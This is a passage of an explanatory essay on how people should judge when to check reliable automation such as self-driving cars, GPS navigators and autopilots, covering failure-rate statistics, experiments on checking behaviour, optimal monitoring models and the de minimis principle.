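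"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not show their cars to be safe by test driving alone. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time, and fleets have since grown well beyond the paper's example of a hundred cars. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But that target assumes no deaths at all, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's software also changed over those miles, so they did not all test the same system.

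In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues (2023) found no reported injuries in the company's first million miles without a driver. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, human drivers would have a 46% chance of matching that record. At the 3.8 injury crashes per million miles implied by Waymo's later comparison, they would have a 2% chance. Whether the record is unremarkable or fairly strong evidence of safer driving depends on which human drivers are the right comparison.

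### Which past trips count?

The same difficulty arises for any estimate drawn from past cases. Philosophers call it the reference-class problem. One event belongs to many classes with different failure rates, and the data alone do not determine which class to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with life insurance. To estimate the chance that a customer will die within a year, the insurer looks at people like her. Nobody is like her in every way, so the insurer has to decide which differences to ignore, and the estimate depends on that decision.

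A driver with 3,000 clean trips has the same problem. Suppose 30 of those trips went through an area where somebody jams GPS. The bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to the driver's usual mix of trips. For the jamming area alone, the bound is 3/30, or 10%. The record gives no bound for a road the driver has never used, unless that road resembles the old ones.

Software updates are harder to deal with because the user usually can't tell how much the old trips still count. They count in full if the update only changed the colours on the map, but may count for very little if it replaced the program that recognises lane markings. Starting again from zero would be safe but too pessimistic, because the new version probably shares most of its code with the old one. A compromise is to count each old trip as a fraction of a trip, though there is no formula for choosing the fraction. At one tenth, 3,000 old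 trips and 100 new ones make 400, for a bound of 3/400, or about 1 in 133.

Roth and Tolbert argue that large amounts of data make the problem smaller. If two statistical models fit the past equally well but often disagree about individual cases, an analyst can check what happened in those cases and correct whichever model did worse. A company with millions of recorded trips can use this method to find out whether a type of road or a software version makes a difference. This improves predictions across many trips but doesn't settle the probability for a single trip. A driver who reaches an unusual junction the morning after an update still belongs to a class with very few members.

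Pooling also works less well when many cars fail at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars and blocked traffic across the city. The rule of three treats trips as independent, but these cars all met the same problem at the same time. A million trips with the power on are little more useful than one for predicting what a fleet will do in a blackout.

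### The long tail of failures

Two machines can also have the same failure rate for different reasons. In a workshop presentation, the self-driving safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, the engineers see only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

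In a position paper introduced in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that simply driving a car and fixing each failure as it appears may never make the car safe enough.

An engineer with a log of failures could tell these two cars apart using the Good-Turing estimate, though a driver could not. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the log contains *N* failures, and *N*₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is *N*₁/*N*. The reason is that *N*₁ of the *N* failures have no match elsewhere in the log, so each of those would have been of a new kind if it had come last.

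Over a billion miles, each of Koopman's cars has about 1,000 surprises. If the surprises come in 100 kinds, almost none of the kinds appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, and the estimated chance is 99%. Most real logs are probably somewhere in between. A delivery company that has recorded 40 navigation failures, 10 of them the only one of their kind, should expect about one in four future failures to be a new kind.

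The result depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. A road closed for a foot race and a road closed by a burst water main could count as one kind of failure or two. The method also requires observed failures, so a user who has seen none cannot apply it.

A long tail of rare kinds of failure does not by itself make a machine dangerous. Koopman's two cars are equally safe when testing begins, and a crash rate measured over enough miles already includes them in about the right proportion. The tail matters more because fixing past failures will improve safety less than the engineers hope, and because a user who has learned to watch for the familiar failures is poorly protected against the rest.

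The long tail of rare cases also makes it risky to assume that a good record in one place will hold in another. Koopman (2026) argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxi companies are encountering more of these cases because they now drive more miles in more cities. Many of the cases combine ordinary things in an unusual way. For example, a car should treat a stop sign differently depending on whether a pedestrian is leaning on the pole or a construction worker is holding it up. Even a large record may not include the worst failures. Koopman compares this to sampling a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so the sample would probably not include a winner, and an estimate of the lottery's payouts based on it would miss the largest one.

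### What people learn from experience

Few drivers calculate any of this. Psychologists call a choice a "decision from description" when people are told the odds, and a "decision from experience" when they have to learn them. Someone who has read a navigator's failure rate and someone who has used it for years may know the same thing, but they tend to act on it differently.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read the odds of two gambles and chose one. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes, then chose one to play for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64%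 took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled. Checking a machine is a similar choice, since it means accepting a small, certain loss to avoid a rare, large one.

Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All the differences were in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare outcomes too little weight, although one was not statistically significant. The samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 presses, or about seven per button. An outcome with a 10% chance on each press has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. Overall, 78% of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds.

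Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) studied checking directly in *Click Or Skip*. They begin with a lorry driver who left Turkey for Gibraltar in 2008 and arrived at Gibraltar Point, a nature reserve on the east coast of England. Pressing the "show route" button once would have revealed the mistake.

In each of the first three experiments, 48 participants chose between "Check" and "Continue" 100 times. They had to learn the payoffs from the screen, which showed after every round what both choices would have earned. A point was worth about half a US cent. In the table, the payoff after "or" came up in 10% of rounds.

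| Situation imitated | Payoff for skipping | Payoff for checking | Average, skip / check | Checked in round 1 | Checked over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden charges in a short contract | +2 or −11 | +1 or −1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 71% | 41% |
| Text message while driving | 0 always | +1 or −10 | 0 / −0.1 | 73% | 64% |
| Looking further after a good offer | +1 or +11 | +2 or +1 | 2.0 / 1.9 | 75% | 64% |

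In the contract experiment, checking gave better results on average, but in nine rounds out of ten it lost participants a point and found nothing. They soon checked too little, with the share who checked falling from 71% in the first round to 23% in the third. In the other two experiments, checking gave worse results on average but helped in nine rounds out of ten, and participants checked too much. In all three experiments, they tended to go by the usual result rather than the average.

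Participants in the contract experiment lost little money by their mistakes. Each skipped about 59 checks, losing an average of a tenth of a point per check, or roughly three cents over the session. They may not be as careless near a shoal. On the other hand, learning was easier in the experiment than it is on the road, where drivers who skip a check seldom find out what it would have revealed.

The fourth experiment tested ways of getting people to check more. Forty participants could take a gamble that usually lost 1 point but won 10 in a tenth of rounds, decline it, or pay to find out first whether it would win. Paying to find out was the best policy on average, but in any single round one of the other choices would have done better. Participants checked in 17.7% of rounds. When Roth and colleagues cut the cost of checking by 80%, the figure rose to 27.3%. When they kept the original cost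 and added a small bonus for checking, worth the same on average as the cut, it rose to 60%. With the bonus, checking was the best choice in three quarters of the rounds. People seem to care less about the cost of checking than about how often it turns out to be the best choice.

### Too few experiences, or too little weight?

Researchers disagree about why people who learn from experience neglect rare events, and Barron and Ursino (2013) describe both sides in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Hertwig and colleagues thought that decisions from experience needed their own theory. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that sampling error could explain the neglect. A student who presses a button seven times and never sees its rare, large loss makes no error of judgement by ignoring that loss, because the student has no evidence that it exists.

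Sampling error of that kind cannot explain the checking experiments. Over 100 rounds with full feedback, a participant would see about ten rare events, and the chance of seeing none was about 1 in 38,000. Roth and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people recall between one and nine past rounds and pick the option that did best in them. Someone who recalls five rounds will miss an event with a 10% chance 59% of the time. The model predicted a checking rate of 34% for the contract experiment, close to the actual 41%, and 64% for the other two, which matched the actual rates. Its predictions were poor for the first round, when most people checked.

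The good fit shows that people can have enough experience and still act on a small part of it. It does not prove that they recall past rounds in this way, since a model that simply gave rare events less weight might fit as well. If users have never met the failure, telling them its true rate should help, but if they go by a handful of recent trips, the effect of telling them may wear off. In one experiment, people knew the odds and chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback, experience outweighed the stated odds and they switched to the gamble. Neither preference was a mistake, since the two options are equally good on average.

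If a failure happens once in 100,000 trips, lack of experience is enough to explain why drivers ignore it. After 3,000 trips, 97% of them have never had one. The other 3% are likely to overestimate the risk, because one failure in 3,000 trips suggests a rate more than thirty times too high.

### The first failure

Some researchers think people are especially likely to miss a machine's first failure, and that they then become more watchful and catch later ones. Parasuraman and Manzey note in their review that the evidence for this first-failure effect is mixed. Some experiments found that people did much worse on the first failure than on later ones, and others did not.

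The effect is hard to measure because each participant can have only one first failure. If 12 out of 20 participants miss it, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The first failure also tends to follow the longest stretch of uneventful watching, so a participant may miss it because of tiredness rather than misplaced trust. People in a laboratory may also suspect that the experimenter has arranged a failure, which drivers on their way to work have no reason to think.

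It is also unclear how much a user should adjust after a failure. By Laplace's rule, a first failure on trip 3,001 roughly doubles the estimated failure rate, from 1 in 3,002 to 2 in 3,003. That could justify checking the navigator somewhat more, but hardly giving it up. A larger change makes sense if the user had thought that kind of failure impossible. For example, a single silent failure, once discovered, refutes the belief that the machine always gives a warning.

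People can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure, as the Royal Majesty's crew did from chopping. This is a problem for trainers who stage failures.

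## When is checking worth its cost?

A driver can't decide whether to check a navigator from its failure rate alone, because the decision also depends on how long the check takes and how much harm an error could do. If checking takes an hour and an error adds five minutes to the trip, checking wastes time even if the navigator is wrong on every trip. But a glance that could prevent a death may be worthwhile even if the machine is wrong only once in a million trips.

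A simple normative model compares what a check saves on average with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *q* the chance that the check reveals the error in time to do something about it, *L* the loss that the person would then avoid, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* × *q* > *c*/*L*. The ratio *c*/*L* is the break-even point, which a user can often work out without knowing much about the machine.

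The loss *L* includes only what this check would save, given the other checks the person will make. Suppose the GPS on a ship like the Royal Majesty is wrong without warning on one voyage in 10,000, and every such voyage would end in a $7 million grounding if nobody caught the error. The average loss without any checks is then $700 a voyage. An hour of star sights, by an officer whose time is worth $18 an hour, would be worth its cost if it were the only check. But if the officers are going to compare two position receivers near the shoals anyway, and the comparison catches 99 errors out of 100, the star sights can save at most $7 a voyage, which is less than the $18 they cost.

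### A detour, a glance and an hour of watching

The break-even point varies widely between checks. In the examples below, a person's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second.

A driver could spend ten minutes before each trip checking the navigator's route to avoid a half-hour detour. The check costs $3 and the detour $9, so the check is worthwhile only if *p* × *q* is more than one third. The hourly value of the driver's time doesn't affect this threshold, because both losses are measured in time. A navigator that caused such detours on a third of trips would not stay on the market, so drivers are right to skip this check. But for a driver who would miss a $500 flight, the break-even point is 3/500, or 1 in 167, and ten minutes with the map could make sense in an area where the navigator has a poor record.

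A two-second glance costs one cent. If it could prevent a $10 million loss, which is somewhat less than the value US transport officials place on preventing a death, the glance is worth its cost when *p* × *q* is more than one in a billion.

Continuous watching costs much more, at $18 an hour. If watching always prevents the death, it breaks even against the same $10 million loss when the machine has a failure that would otherwise be fatal about once every 556,000 hours (10,000,000 ÷ 18). At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about once every 17 million miles.

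Whether a driver should watch a car that steers itself therefore depends on the car. Suppose an unsupervised car caused deaths at the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3 million hours, and watching would cost at least $55 million for each death it prevented. Counting injuries and damage as well would make watching more worthwhile, but the time would probably still be better spent on something else. By contrast, the driver-assistance systems that the American Automobile Association tested in 2020 had a problem about every 8 miles, or nearly four an hour at the same speed. Watching one of those systems is worth the cost if more than one problem in 2 million would otherwise kill somebody, and the true share was probably much higher.

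The $18 is also debatable, because a person in the driver's seat cannot do much else with the time and many people don't mind looking at the road. If watching costs them only $6 an hour more than daydreaming, the break-even point moves to one fatal failure in about 1.7 million hours.

### Checks that miss the error

All these figures assume that the check works. When *q* falls, the machine has to be wrong more often to justify the same effort.

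| Check | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even failure rate if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes verifying a route | $3 | $9 | 1 trip in 3 | 2 trips in 3 | Never pays |
| Two-second glance | 1 cent | $10 million | 1 in 1 billion glances | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100 million |
| An hour of watching | $18 | $10 million | 1 in 556,000 hours | 1 in 278,000 | 1 in 55,600 |

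If *q* is below one third, the route check is never worth its cost, because *p* would have to be more than 1. A low *q* hardly affects the glance, which is worth a cent even if it catches only one error in ten, unless the machine is extraordinarily reliable.

If a check has a *q* of zero, no failure rate or loss is large enough to make it worthwhile. The hourly plot on the Royal Majesty had a *q* of zero as a check on the GPS, though a comparison with Loran-C could have caught the failure and would have taken about as much effort.

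Watching becomes less worthwhile over long periods, because each hour costs the same while *q* drops. The University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits* describes studies in which lifeguards became significantly worse at detection after 10 to 30 minutes of monitoring, whatever their experience. If a driver catches 90% of failures at first and 50% later on, the break-even point moves from one fatal failure in 500,000 hours to one in 278,000. The later hours are also when a machine that has worked perfectly all day seems least in need of watching.

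### Should a person or a machine do the checking?

If people are poor at watching for failures, perhaps another machine should do it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between the human and the machine, based on expected value, the average result over many cases. Applying it requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure, meaning its probability before anyone has looked.

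The calculation is short. Let *M* be the extra cost of missing a failure rather than catching it, and *F* the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly doing nothing. A detector's errors then cost, on average,

*p* × miss rate × *M* + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × *F*.

The machine is the better detector if its total is lower, which means that

*p* × (human miss rate − machine miss rate) × *M* > (1 − *p*) × (machine false-alarm rate − human false-alarm rate) × *F*.

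Suppose a failure occurs on one flight in 10,000. A pilot misses 30% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal flights, while a warning system misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 1%. Over a million flights, the warning system catches 25 more failures than the pilot but raises about 9,000 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 360 times as bad as a false alarm. If failures occur on only one flight in a million, a miss has to be about 36,000 times as bad.

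Under the formula, a detector with fewer misses and fewer false alarms is better at any failure rate and any costs. If two detectors have the same miss rate, only false alarms matter. As failures become very rare, with the costs fixed, the left side shrinks towards zero and the detector with fewer false alarms is better, even if it misses nearly every failure. If a miss is costly enough, the detector with fewer misses is better regardless of false alarms. When failures are both rare and disastrous, the choice therefore depends on the actual numbers. People disagree about whether to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss at all, and Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

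The checking rule is a special case of this comparison, with "nobody checks" as the alternative. Nobody has a miss rate of 100% and no false alarms. A person who checks will sometimes overrule a machine that was right, and including this changes the rule to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *F*,

where *a* is the share of checks on a correct machine that end in a false alarm. For a driver who wrongly overrules the navigator on one check in 1,000 and loses ten minutes each time, the extra term is 0.3 cents. For an airline crew that breaks off a good approach at a cost of $2,000, the same error rate adds $2, which is 200 times the cost of the glance. So a check can be very cheap to make and still be expensive, if people are likely to misread what they see.

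### Senders and the gauges

Most checks are repeated, and the user has to decide how often to look. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders approached this question by treating a person watching instruments as a device that samples a signal.

The bandwidth of a signal is the highest frequency it contains, and in practice it describes how fast the signal can change. According to the sampling theorem of Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, evenly spaced readings are enough to reconstruct a signal completely if there are more than 2*W* per second, where *W* is the bandwidth in hertz (cycles per second). For example, a pointer whose fastest swing takes ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz, so an observer has to read it slightly more often than every five seconds. An observer who read it once per swing would see it in the same place each time and might conclude that it wasn't moving.

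Senders predicted that people watching several gauges would look at each about 2*W* times per second. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how the 1964 experiment tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz. A camera filmed the students' eyes, and Senders analysed three minutes of film from each hour. The number of glances per second rose almost exactly in a straight line with bandwidth:

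glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44 × *W*.

That is close to the prediction. For the fastest dial, the theorem requires 1.28 glances a second and the fitted line gives 1.61.

The fit was worse in later experiments with six dials, some of them much slower. The relationship was still a straight line, but its slope was only 0.61. The five high-school students in these experiments looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theorem required, and at the fastest about half as often. Perhaps they forgot where the slow pointers had been and had to look again. An observer who can judge a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many readings. This could partly explain why the students looked at the fast dials less often than required, but not why the results with four dials and six differed.

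In 2018, Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line as Senders. They also recorded the pointers' movements, which Senders had been unable to do. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving pointers, so they were not checking at fixed intervals. The slope also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 with the fast dials in the middle of the panel but only 0.44 with them at the corners, apparently because people avoided the longer eye movements.

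The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. On the slowest dial, where crossings were rarest, they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. They had looked at that dial far more often than the theorem required, but the looks were brief, and they could easily miss a crossing that came between looks.

In a follow-up, *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) had 33 students watch the same kind of display, but in half the trials they could see only the dial they were looking at. Without peripheral vision, the students no longer spread their attention effectively across the dials. Movement at the edge of vision had therefore partly guided the glances that seemed to follow a learned schedule. A silent failure produces no such movement, so nothing on the Royal Majesty's radar map would have drawn an officer's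 eye.

### Adding the stakes

In Senders's experiments, every dial was equally important, and the only drawback of looking at one was not being able to look at another. Real instruments differ in importance. In the middle of the twentieth century, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues filmed the eyes of 40 pilots during landings and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved most. Nobody can tell whether he was right, because Fitts did not record the readings. The distinction between importance and movement matters a great deal for reliable machines, because their displays may hardly change for months even when lives depend on them.

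In 1970, Thomas Sheridan also took into account the value and cost of looking. Just after a look, a supervisor knows the state of the machine and can act accordingly. As that information ages, the supervisor's actions gradually become less suitable, until the next look. The best interval between looks gives the highest average return after subtracting the cost of looking. At that interval, the supervisor looks again when the return from acting on old information has fallen to that average.

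The simplest version applies to a silent failure that does more damage the longer it lasts. Let the machine fail *r* times per hour on average, let each hour of undetected failure cost *k* dollars, and let each check cost *c* dollars and always find the failure. If the checks are *T* hours apart, a failure lasts on average half an interval before somebody finds it. The total cost per hour is therefore

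*c*/*T* + *r* × *k* × *T*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* × *k*)).

Suppose that comparing two receivers takes ten seconds of an officer's time, worth 5 cents, that the GPS fails silently once in 10,000 hours, and that a ship on the wrong course wastes $500 an hour in fuel and time. The best interval between checks is then √2 hours, or about 85 minutes. For a GPS that is a hundred times as reliable, it is about 14 hours, because the interval grows only with the square root of the reliability. The interval also shrinks with the square root of the hourly cost of an undetected error. If that cost averages $50,000 near a coast, the best interval for the original receiver is 8 or 9 minutes.

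A different rule applies when there is a deadline. Suppose that a car's steering system makes errors that are harmless for ten seconds and then fatal. A two-second glance every ten seconds catches all of them for a fifth of the cost of continuous watching, and breaks even at one such error in about 2.8 million hours. Glancing every 20 seconds would halve the cost but would also halve the share of errors caught. There is nothing to gain from a compromise, so the driver should either glance every ten seconds or not bother at all. The failure rate decides which of these is better but has no effect on the ten seconds. (Many steering errors leave only a second or two, and then glances are no substitute for watching.)

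This may help explain an odd result in Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The paper assigned costs to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The optimal sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. A fixed deadline for catching each failure is one way to get that result, but the result would not hold for a machine that fails so rarely that checking is no longer worthwhile.

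When a pilot has many instruments to watch, looking at one delays looking at the others. In the 1960s, Jaime Carbonell modelled the instruments as a queue. Each instrument's risk is the harm that would result if it went out of limits, multiplied by the chance that it has done so since the last look. That chance grows with time. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Even an altimeter that seldom goes out of limits eventually reaches the front of the queue, and it gets there sooner when the aircraft is near the ground, where an error would do more harm.

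Christopher Wickens and his colleagues later combined these ideas in the SEEV model, which predicts where people will look from four things: salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move), expectancy (how often something happens there) and value (how much it matters). An ideal monitor would go by expectancy and value, treat effort only as a drawback, and respond to salience only when it was a sign that something had happened. People who follow all four will therefore neglect an instrument that is inconspicuous, awkward to look at and almost always normal, such as a backup position receiver, unless they consider it very important.

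### Complacent, sceptical and eutactic monitors

In 2003, Moray used an optimal sampling rate to define "complacent" in a way that an investigator could test. A monitor who samples less often than the optimum is complacent, one who samples more often is sceptical, and one who samples at the optimal rate is what Moray called "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered.

Under these definitions, missing a failure does not by itself show that an officer was complacent. Suppose the optimum is to compare two receivers every 20 minutes, and a fault lasts ten minutes and then clears. An officer who keeps to the optimum will miss half of such faults. An officer who compares the receivers every five minutes will catch them all and look better in the accident report, but will have less time for the radar and the windows. To show complacency, an investigator needs a record of how often the officer looked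 and the optimum to compare it with.

The definition does not explain why someone checks too rarely. Aerossurance reports that the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed dropping the word "complacency" and talking instead about how people perceive a risk and how much of it they will tolerate. The same distinction can be made with the checking rule. One officer may underestimate *p* or *L*, while another estimates both correctly but requires a bigger benefit before making the effort. An employee may also skip a worthwhile check without misjudging anything, because the employee would have to do the checking while others would bear the loss.

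### Real failures do not behave like dials

The most serious objection to the sampling models is that they assume a signal of known bandwidth, which real failures don't have. Senders's students could learn within seconds which pointers were fast because the pointers moved all the time, whereas a cable coming loose is a single, abrupt event. A sudden jump contains frequencies with no upper limit, so no finite number of readings per second satisfies the sampling theorem. A user also can't learn how often to check from a record with no failures, because it only sets an upper limit on how often the machine fails.

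The objection is weaker when the consequences of an abrupt failure develop slowly. After the Royal Majesty's cable came loose, the position error grew by about half a mile an hour over 33 hours. Even without knowing how often cables come loose, an officer could see that a comparison every hour or two would catch such an error well before it mattered. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a similar case in the air. The automatic throttle of an Airbus A300 off Florida disengaged without the pilots noticing, and the aircraft gradually slowed to almost 40 knots below the set speed and stalled. Although the throttle disengaged in an instant, the pilots could have discovered this by checking the airspeed at any time during the slowdown.

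Automation can also hide the drift. In another of Sheridan and Nadler's cases, an ATR-72 was collecting ice near Chicago in 1994 and had begun to roll to the right. The autopilot corrected the roll without the crew knowing, until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft then rolled sharply, and the crew could not recover it. Checking the heading often would have had a very low *q*, because the autopilot was keeping the heading normal. A useful check would have measured how much the autopilot was correcting.

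The failure rate can rise without notice, for instance after a software update. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation. The operator has to infer it from a few local errors, some of them due to chance, while doing the rest of the job. A fixed checking interval based on last year's failure rate would then be too long, and the operator might not find out for some time. This is a reason to check more often after an update or in unfamiliar surroundings, and less often again as evidence of reliability builds up.

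The models can also underestimate the cost of a check. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 176 feet during a two-second glance at a navigator. If looking away from the road adds one chance in 100 million of the same $10 million loss, the glance costs 11 cents instead of one, and the break-even point rises to about 1 in 91 million. Even if each two-second check is worthwhile by itself, a thousand of them would take a pilot more than half an hour. When there isn't enough time for every worthwhile check, making one means giving up what another could have found. Moray's sceptical monitor goes wrong this way, by making some checks at the expense of others.

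### Dropping expensive checks and keeping cheap ones

These objections make precise intervals doubtful, but the checking rule often works with a very rough estimate of *p*. When a check takes a long time compared with the delay it could prevent, the break-even point is so high that a little experience is enough to show that *p* is below it. By the same 95% standard as the rule of three, eight trips without a detour rule out a navigator that is wrong a third of the time, and the driver can stop spending ten minutes checking every route. A driver who kept checking every route after years of good service would be too sceptical in Moray's sense.

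Experience cannot justify skipping a two-second glance that might prevent a death. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, a driver would need 3 billion trips without a failure, and no driver or fleet has a record that long. Even if the glance costs 11 cents and misses nine errors in ten, it would take about 27 million trips without a failure to justify skipping it. Reliability may justify fewer glances, and it can certainly justify giving up continuous watching if the machine is good enough. But a good record is seldom a reason to omit a cheap check when the loss would be large. Better reasons are that the check could not reveal the error, that another check already covers it, or that looking away is dangerous.

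None of these reasons applied to the second receiver on the Royal Majesty. Comparing the two receivers near the shoals might have taken 30 seconds of an officer's time, worth 15 cents, and the grounding cost $7 million. The comparison was therefore worth making if it would prevent a grounding on more than one voyage in 47 million. The officers had made perhaps 150 voyages, and would have needed about 140 million without a failure before their experience alone could justify skipping it.

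## Can a very small chance of disaster be ignored?

Under the checking rule, a large enough loss can justify checking for a failure that will almost certainly never happen. Many people find that hard to accept. They would say that a one-in-a-million chance is effectively zero and that sensible people ignore such chances when making decisions.

People can sensibly ignore a risk because its expected cost, the probability times the loss, is low. Suppose a navigator adds five minutes to one trip in a thousand. At $18 an hour, the delay costs $1.50, or 0.15 cents per trip on average. A two-second glance costs one cent, more than it could save on average, so the checking rule alone explains why it isn't worth making for that purpose.

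Ignoring a risk because its probability is low, however large the loss, can mean ignoring a high expected cost. If an autopilot makes an error that would kill the driver on one trip in a million, and a death counts as a $10 million loss, the expected cost is $10 per trip, the same as a thousand glances. To justify ignoring this risk because one in a million is practically zero, a driver needs the de minimis principle, which holds that people may disregard risks whose probability is below some threshold. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

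Ignoring a risk also differs from accepting it, as *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) points out. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine does enough good. Someone who follows the de minimis principle ignores a very small risk without weighing it against the benefits.

### From Buffon to Pascal's mugger

The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold for ignoring small chances in 1777, while trying to solve a gambling puzzle called the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the average winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), and there are infinitely many prizes, so the average is infinite. Yet three players in four win $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play.

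Buffon's answer was to leave out prizes that were too unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that he based his threshold on a healthy 56-year-old man, who does not worry about dying within the next 24 hours even though mortality tables put the odds against it at 10,189 to 1. Buffon concluded that people may disregard any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, which assumes that they are right to ignore the risks they do ignore.

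In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a different reason for ignoring very small chances. Everyone agrees that a decision maker should ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that no rule can demand infinite precision, so every decision must have some threshold below which a rational person may treat a probability as zero. The threshold can differ from one decision to the next. Smith only permits people to ignore probabilities below it, but Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that they should. One of Monton's cases is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises to repay it by magic with a thousand quadrillion happy days. Anyone who maximizes expected value and gives the promise even a tiny chance of being true has to pay if the promised reward is large enough.

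The proposed thresholds for ignoring a small probability are very far apart. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists Buffon's 1 in 10,000, the Marquis de Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 and Monton's 1 in about 2 quadrillion, which is roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. Monton thinks each person may set their own. A one-in-a-million autopilot error is 2 billion times as likely as anything Monton would ignore, so a driver could not use his threshold to justify never looking up, though people could use it to dismiss the promises of Pascal's mugger. Buffon's threshold would justify the driver's inattention, but it would also let people ignore nearly every danger of a single car journey.

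A more recent defence, Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, argues that there can be good reasons to round a tiny probability to zero when the evidence is too coarse to estimate it. This is plausible for the mugger, since there is hardly more reason to think that paying brings the reward than that refusing does. It is less convincing for an autopilot. A driver who has made 3,000 trips without a failure can't tell a failure rate of one in a million from zero, but a driver who thinks the two equally likely should use the average, 1 in 2 million. The expected cost is then still $5 per trip, and checking certainly reduces it.

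### Cutting a risk into pieces

The usual complaint about thresholds is that they are arbitrary. The philosopher Martin Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% higher. He proposed a vague threshold, under which some cases are undecided but a risk of one in a trillion is still negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the number of people exposed matters too. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably kill nobody in a population of 100, while a risk of one in a trillion would kill about 100 million in a population of 10²⁰.

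They then argue that the threshold causes problems whether people apply it locally or globally. If people apply it locally, to one town or one decision at a time, each town can dismiss a risk that is almost certain to kill somebody in the country as a whole. Applying it globally means adding up a risk over everyone it will ever affect, in combination with everything else those people will be exposed to. Nobody can do that, and trying would defeat the principle's purpose of saving effort.

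Buffon's example has this problem. A man of 56 who ignores a 1 in 10,190 chance of dying today has about a 3.5% chance of dying within the year, which is a good reason to make a will. The same problem arises when someone divides a risk by its causes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000 and a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, half of it from one type and half from another. The total risk is above the threshold, but the risk of each type is below it. A long tail of failures is easy to divide this way. In Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind looks negligible by itself, but together they occur once per million miles.

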